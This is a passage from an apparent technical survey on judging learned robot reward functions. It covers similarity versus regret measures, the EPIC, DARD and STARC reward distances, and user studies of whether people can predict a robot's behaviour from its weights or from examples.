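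Dennler and colleagues used estimates that did come from learning, and their results are more favourable to similarity. They compared three ways of choosing queries in eight simulated settings and reported both similarity and regret, averaged over many rounds. In all eight settings, the three methods ranked in the same order on both measures. So similarity may be good enough to decide which method is better on average, even though it is a poor guide to how one person's robot will behave.

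Converting a similarity into an amount of regret is harder. One of the three methods had almost the same regret in two tasks, 0.032 in driving and 0.033 in choosing a robot's voice, although its similarity was 0.93 in the first and 0.82 in the second. The two tasks have different features, so a unit of regret may not mean quite the same thing in both.

### Why compare vectors at all?

Reporting regret alone is not enough, because it describes only the tasks in which someone measured it. In the original corridor, a robot with weights (1, 5) has no regret if the true weights are (1, 1). When a parked cart makes the small detour take 15 seconds, the person wants A and this robot takes C, for a regret of 4. Weights of (1, 0.6) and (1, 0.7) both lead to A, so the other robot's regret falls from 0.1 to zero. In this case, similarity would have predicted the results after the change better than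 the original regret did.

An advantage of similarity is that it does not depend on any one environment, and someone with exactly the right weights can plan well in all of them. Reward can carry over poorly from one task to another, as the last column of the table shows. In the car and driving problems, the average correlation between reward in a training task and reward in a test task was less than 0.5. The order of the estimates carried over better in the driving problem, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

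The usual remedy in machine learning is to measure regret in many test tasks. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest also searching for the tasks in which the estimate does worst. A designer with a fast planner could do this by moving obstacles and recording the largest regret.

### Comparing rewards without planning

Computing regret requires a planner, and for complicated robots planning can take hours and still fail. A poor result may then be the planner's fault rather than the reward's. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance between two rewards that needs no planning, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has two steps:

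1. Remove shaping. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can be any function of the state. Ng and two colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which policy is best. EPIC cancels it by adding to each reward R(s, a, s′) the average of γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′), where the capital letters S, A and S′ stand for states and actions drawn at random.
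2. Compute the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

This can be better than comparing weights. For the earlier robot that is either near a person or away from them, the weight vectors (−1, 0, 0) and (0, 9, −9) predict the same behaviour when γ is 0.9, but their cosine similarity is 0.

If the collection contains each of the four moves that can happen, equally often, the EPIC distance between these rewards is also 0, which here means that they are equivalent. If it contains all eight combinations of state, action and next state, including one in which the robot tries to leave but stays where it is, the distance is 0.91. Both results are defensible, because the two rewards produce the same behaviour in the original environment but different behaviour if the person sometimes follows the robot.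 The designer has to choose which moves to include, and the distance can depend heavily on that choice.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret is at most 16K‖R‖ / (1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward and K is large if the collection includes too few of the moves that the best policies make. With 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and a collection that covers all moves evenly, the multiplier can be as large as 6.4 million times ‖R‖, so the bound has little practical use.

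Their experiments are more encouraging. In a maze where a robot trained on the true reward scored −5.2, robots trained on two learned rewards with EPIC distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one scored −5.5 and −5.6. Two other rewards, with distances of 0.57 and 0.78, led to scores of −27 and −31. The distances still separated good rewards from bad ones after the researchers moved a wall. But the researchers also constructed a reward that was wrong only near one spot, which a randomly moving robot rarely reached. Its distance measured on random movement was only 0.017, but a robot trained on it scored −30. Adding an expert's movements to the data raised the distance to 0.40.

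Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, objected that EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A neural network that has never seen such a move may assign it any reward. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), draws next states from a model of the environment, so the moves it uses are at least close to possible ones. In a simulated arm task, robots scored 33 when trained on a reward learned from preferences and 82 when trained on one fitted directly to reward values. EPIC rated the first reward as slightly closer to the truth, while DARD rated the second as closer.

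DARD assumes that the environment will stay much the same, so it loses some of the advantage of comparing rewards directly. It is also sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward. Impossible moves are probably less of a problem for linear rewards over named features, since a short formula gives less erratic values than a neural network.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved in *STARC* that a small EPIC distance does not guarantee a small regret relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. They proposed a family of distances that bound this relative regret from above and below. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that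 STARC takes more computation, and that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data include only a small part of the possible moves. With eight weights and a fast planner, measuring regret in a few dozen tasks may well be simpler than computing any of these distances.

### Scoring a belief instead of a vector

Many learners end with a belief over weight vectors. A researcher can average the vectors and compute the similarity of that average to the true weights, or compute each vector's similarity to the true weights and average the results. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, use the second method because it accounts for the remaining uncertainty.

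Suppose a single answer rules out every weight vector that points away from the true one and leaves all the others equally likely. The average of the remaining vectors points in exactly the true direction, so its similarity to the true vector is 1. The individual vectors' similarities to the true vector average only 0.64 with two features and 0.27 with nine.

In the corridor, a learner can get a perfect score without asking the person anything. If it starts with all angles from 0° to 90° equally likely, its average vector points at 45°, which exactly matches the direction of a person's weights of (1, 1). The similarity between the vectors in its belief and the true weights averages 0.90. A robot that acts on the average vector has no regret, but one that acts on a vector picked at random from the belief loses 0.9 units of reward on average.

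Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, while a simulated co-teacher taught it out of their sight. Before each of the person's turns, the robot showed something it had already learned. In one version it summarised its belief, and in another it chose whatever would best correct the person's likely picture of that belief. The corrections led to a significantly higher average final similarity. People's own teaching also removed slightly more regret with the corrections, but not significantly. Only the similarity score included the co-teacher's contribution, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the different results.

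### Matching the measure to the claim

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders its measures of a learned reward from weak to strong. The weakest requires only that the reward lead to the right action, and the strongest requires the reward values themselves to match the true ones. Satisfying a strong measure supports more claims, but a learner can also fail it for reasons that don't affect the robot's behaviour.

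| Claim | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| The robot does well at this task | Regret in the task |
| The robot will do well at similar tasks | Average and largest regret in tasks not used for learning |
| The weights show what the person would trade for what | Error in each trade-off ratio, with the range left by the belief |
| The learner has become more certain of the right weights | Average similarity over the belief, with the feature units stated |
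| The reward predicts the person's choices | Accuracy on new questions |
| Two rewards are interchangeable | EPIC, DARD or STARC, with the collection of moves stated |

In a study with real people, there is normally no true vector, which rules out similarity and regret. The researcher can still hold back some of the person's answers and see how many the learned reward predicts. Muslimani and colleagues use a version of this that allows for ties,

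(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number tied only under the reward and Y the number tied only for the person. It runs from −1 to 1, and agreement on two of three pairs gives 0.33.

Such scores depend on which questions are in the test. If every question is about A and C, weights of (1, 7) correctly predict all the answers of a consistent person with weights (1, 3). But a robot using those weights would take C when this person wants B, for a regret of 3. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a low enough test error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic datasets for which the regret can still be high.

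People answer inconsistently, so no reward can predict their answers perfectly. Asking some questions twice helps estimate the best possible accuracy. If someone gives the same answer both times on 85% of repeated questions, and is about equally reliable on every question, the best possible accuracy is about 92%.

The researcher can also show people the robot's behaviour in new situations and ask which method's behaviour they prefer, as Basu and colleagues did with driving. This is the closest substitute for regret, although it cannot reveal a better behaviour that no method found.

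A third option is to give people a goal, so that a true weight vector exists. Because Mirenzi and Admoni showed each participant a picture of the correct table setting, they could compute both similarity and regret. This tests how well people can teach the robot a known goal, but not whether the features can express what those people would have wanted on their own table.

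## Can people predict a robot's behaviour from its weights?

Software can compute the regret of a weight vector, but a designer who reads a list of weights has to do the planning mentally. Suppose the corridor robot has weights of (1, 0.65) for travel time and closeness. Most readers will notice that travel time counts for more. To find out which path the robot takes, they also need each path's feature totals, and then they have to multiply, add and compare:

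| Weights | A, direct | B, small detour | C, wide detour | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.65) | −12.6 | −12.65 | −18 | A |
| (1, 0.7) | −12.8 | −12.7 | −18 | B |
| (1, −1) | −6 | −11 | −18 | A |

With weights (1, 0.65), the robot drives straight past the person, because that path scores 0.05 higher than the small detour. If the display rounds weights to one decimal place, 0.65 becomes 0.7, and a reader who does the arithmetic correctly will predict the small detour. Someone who knows that the robot switches between A and B at a ratio of 2/3 can predict the path without the arithmetic, but that ratio depends on the corridor and isn't in the weight list. The difference in reward is small here, but real robots usually have far more than three paths and two features.

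There is little direct evidence on how well people can predict a robot's behaviour from its weights. Most of the relevant studies use small simulated worlds, and in several the participants write rewards or see another kind of explanation instead of reading a list of named weights.

### Experts writing their own rewards

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, to write a reward for an agent on a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and becomes thirsty with a 10% chance at each step. Its task is to avoid being hungry for as many of 200 steps as possible.

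The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. It is therefore linear in four named features, exactly one of which is on at any time. Participants had an hour to choose the numbers, the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train agents and revise their choices within that hour.

25 of the 30 final rewards led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that failed to express the task. Booth and colleagues planned with each reward directly, using the participant's own discount factor, so poor training can't explain the failures.

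One participant reasoned aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being thirsty is worse than being hungry, and that being both is worst. The rewards matched that ranking: 1 for neither, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. But the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. The food can be nine steps away, and an agent that leaves the water becomes thirsty after ten steps on average. It would typically eat only a few times before walking back at −1 per step, whereas staying at the water would earn it 0.3 on most steps.

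According to Booth and colleagues, 83% of the experts judged states one at a time like this, while only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. A designer who reads weights can make the same mistake, because the sign and rank of every weight may look right while the total reward favours behaviour the designer didn't intend.

Participants couldn't reliably discover the problem by training agents. They tried 4.1 rewards on average, and the food and water moved at random each time they trained a new agent, so a few runs could easily miss the hard layouts. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

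Trial and error can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. In Booth and colleagues' study, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With an algorithm called DDQN, one rejected reward gave an average of about 28 steps without hunger per training episode, while its replacement gave about 0.2.

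The 68% figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The test counted a difference of only four steps per 200-step episode, accepted an advantage with any one of the algorithms, and ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen. But Booth and colleagues found a similar problem in a larger computer experiment. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did while learning from them, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07. To predict what a trained agent will do, people therefore need to know how it learns as well as what its weights are.

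### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, used the same hungry-and-thirsty world to test how well people can judge rewards by reading them. They showed 11 practitioners two rewards at a time, mostly taken from the earlier experts' attempts, and asked which better matched a domain expert's preferences. The participants could also watch 12 recorded runs, ranked by the expert's preference.

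With only the numbers and the recordings, the participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Six of the 11 did no better than chance, although three made no mistakes. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". When they also saw a score for how well each reward's ranking of the runs agreed with the expert's, they were right 93% of the time, and adding a plot of the two rankings raised this to 95%.

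The researchers chose rewards that differed in scale or ranked states by their immediate appeal, so people might do better on ordinary pairs of rewards. The comparison also unfairly favoured the score, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that decided which reward was better. Participants could follow the score without understanding the rewards. The result is better evidence that designers should be given a computed summary than that they became better at reading the numbers.

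In the Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues report an average success rate of 20% for the five people who saw only total rewards, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five people, these figures are possible only if one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. None of the five could check their weights by training an agent during the session, because training takes too long.

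### Knowing the weights and finding the path

A person can know a robot's weights well and still mispredict its behaviour. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions in many measurements, to study agreement between people's and robots' rewards. It found two components, one reflecting how similar the features and weights are and the other how similar the resulting policies are.

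Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, measured each component separately. For the weights, participants ranked the features by importance. Their score was the number of pairwise comparisons they shared with the true ranking, divided by the number of different comparisons in either. With three features, swapping the bottom two leaves two shared comparisons out of four, for a score of 0.5. For the policy, participants drew the best path they could find, and their score was

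1 − (best reward − reward of their path) / (best reward − worst reward).

In the corridor, someone who remembers only that travel time outweighs closeness gets a perfect ranking score for both (1, 0.65) and (1, 0.7), although the robot takes a different path for each. Someone who picks B for (1, 0.65) is wrong about what the robot does but still gets a path score of 0.99, because B is almost as good as A.

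In the first experiment, 51 people saw a heat map of a five-by-five grid that grouped squares with similar rewards, and drew their path on the same grid. The researchers varied how accurately the map conveyed the true rewards. For two different reward patterns, the map's error correlated at −0.83 and −0.97 with the ranking score, but only at −0.68 and −0.63 with the path score. In the second experiment, with 47 people, the rewards were attached to colours, so participants had to read one chart and then plan on another. The correlations with the ranking score were −0.47 and −0.40, and those with the path score were not significant.

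People who received more accurate explanations knew the reward better in both experiments, but planned better in only one. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that turning a reward into a policy is an additional challenge, though they note that some people found the best coloured path by guessing. The maps showed rewards for squares and colours, so people may find it easier or harder to plan with weights on features such as speed and distance.

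The most direct support for showing people the reward comes from Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared many kinds of explanation. Giving people the reward information directly worked well however many features there were, but it took more mental work, and people understood rewards with more features less well. Grouping features into broader concepts was the next best approach, and it reduced the workload when the reward was complicated. In an earlier proposal, *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah suggested that people who see every weight might be unable to turn the weights into a plan.

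A display can spare the reader some of the work of planning. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes an experiment that split 124 people into four groups and scored their understanding of an agent in a simple strategy game. Some participants saw bars showing the agent's predicted future reward of each type, which is close to showing each weight multiplied by its feature's total. Only the group that saw both the bars and maps of what the agent was attending to did significantly better than the group with no explanation.

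*Rules or Weights?* (2026) applies two tests to software that classifies cases, and robot researchers could use them too. In the first, people predict the output for a given case. In the second, they change one attribute of the case to change the output. For the corridor robot with weights of (1, 0.65), a researcher using the second test might ask people how much slower the direct path would have to be before the robot took the small detour. The answer is just over 0.05 seconds, which few people would guess from the weights.

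### Learning the trade-offs from examples

A robot can also show people examples of its behaviour instead of its weights. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, taught people a simulated car's driving style through examples chosen by an algorithm. They argued that passengers need a sense of the reward's trade-offs but don't need to be able to write the reward down.

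The car's weights were −64 for closeness to another car, −1 for departing from its starting speed, −0.5 for distance from its goal, and −0.1 each for acceleration and turning. A reader would probably expect an extremely timid driver, but Huang and colleagues describe the car as "not overly cautious about staying away from other cars". The mismatch may arise because they normalised the other four features to run from 0 to 1 but did not normalise closeness.

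To choose the examples, the algorithm needs a model of how people learn from them. A perfect learner could identify the car's weights from a single example, because every other set of weights the researchers considered would produce at least a slightly different trajectory. People can't see such small differences. In the most successful model, people rule out a set of weights only if the trajectory it predicts looks clearly different from the one they saw.

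The researchers recruited 191 people online for the first experiment and excluded 30 who failed an attention check. After seeing the examples, each participant predicted which of four trajectories the car would take in each of six new traffic situations. The score combined correctness with confidence, so it can't be converted to a percentage of correct predictions. Participants who saw examples chosen with the most successful model scored significantly better than those who saw the single example for a perfect learner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than those who saw eight random situations (p = 0.23).

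The variety of the examples mattered, but their number made almost no difference. People who saw the car merge in front of another car but never behind one tended to think it would always merge in front. They predicted its behaviour worse than people who had seen neither manoeuvre. When Huang and colleagues chose examples that covered every kind of manoeuvre, participants did better than with random situations (p = 0.049), though this result might not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

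Similarly, in the corridor, someone who sees a robot with weights of (1, 1) take the small detour every day may not expect it to switch to the direct path when the parked cart is in the way. A careful observer who saw the robot in both situations could work out that the trade-off ratio is between 2/3 and 5/3.

Observers may not be thinking about trade-offs. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) found that people reconstruct an agent's behaviour differently in different contexts, so an algorithm that assumes they always infer a reward may choose unhelpful examples to show them. People also misread explanations of an agent's goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants tried to identify which of four goals a game-playing agent had, such as eating dots or losing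 a life. With one type of explanation they were right 53% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. With another, they consistently mistook the agent's goal for a different one.

### The case for showing the weights anyway

A list of weights can show errors that are not visible in examples of a robot's behaviour. In the table at the start of this section, a robot with weights of (1, −1) takes the direct path, just like one with (1, 0.65). Watching them in this corridor would not show that the first robot is rewarded for being near people, but a designer who knows how the feature is defined could see this immediately from the minus sign. The error might become visible in the robot's behaviour only in a wide hall, where it could follow someone around.

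A forgotten feature is also easier to notice in a list. If nothing on the list concerns blocking doorways, a designer can ask why before the robot reaches a doorway. When the robot's uncertainty is about one named feature, telling people which feature can help them more than showing them the robot's current behaviour, as Merker and colleagues found with corrective demonstrations.

The designer can then change one number and rerun the planner to see how the behaviour changes. This is a strong argument for weights over a large neural network, where no single number corresponds to closeness. The designer also doesn't need to work out the plan mentally, provided that replanning is fast. Replanning takes an instant in the corridor, but in Lunar Lander each new set of weights requires training another agent.

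Wilde and colleagues consider setting weights unintuitive, so they show factory operators alternative paths instead. A designer could do both, editing the weights and then looking at the resulting paths in several environments. Raising the closeness weight from 0.65 to 0.7 makes the robot take the small detour in the original corridor, but when the parked cart is in the way, the robot still drives straight past the person.
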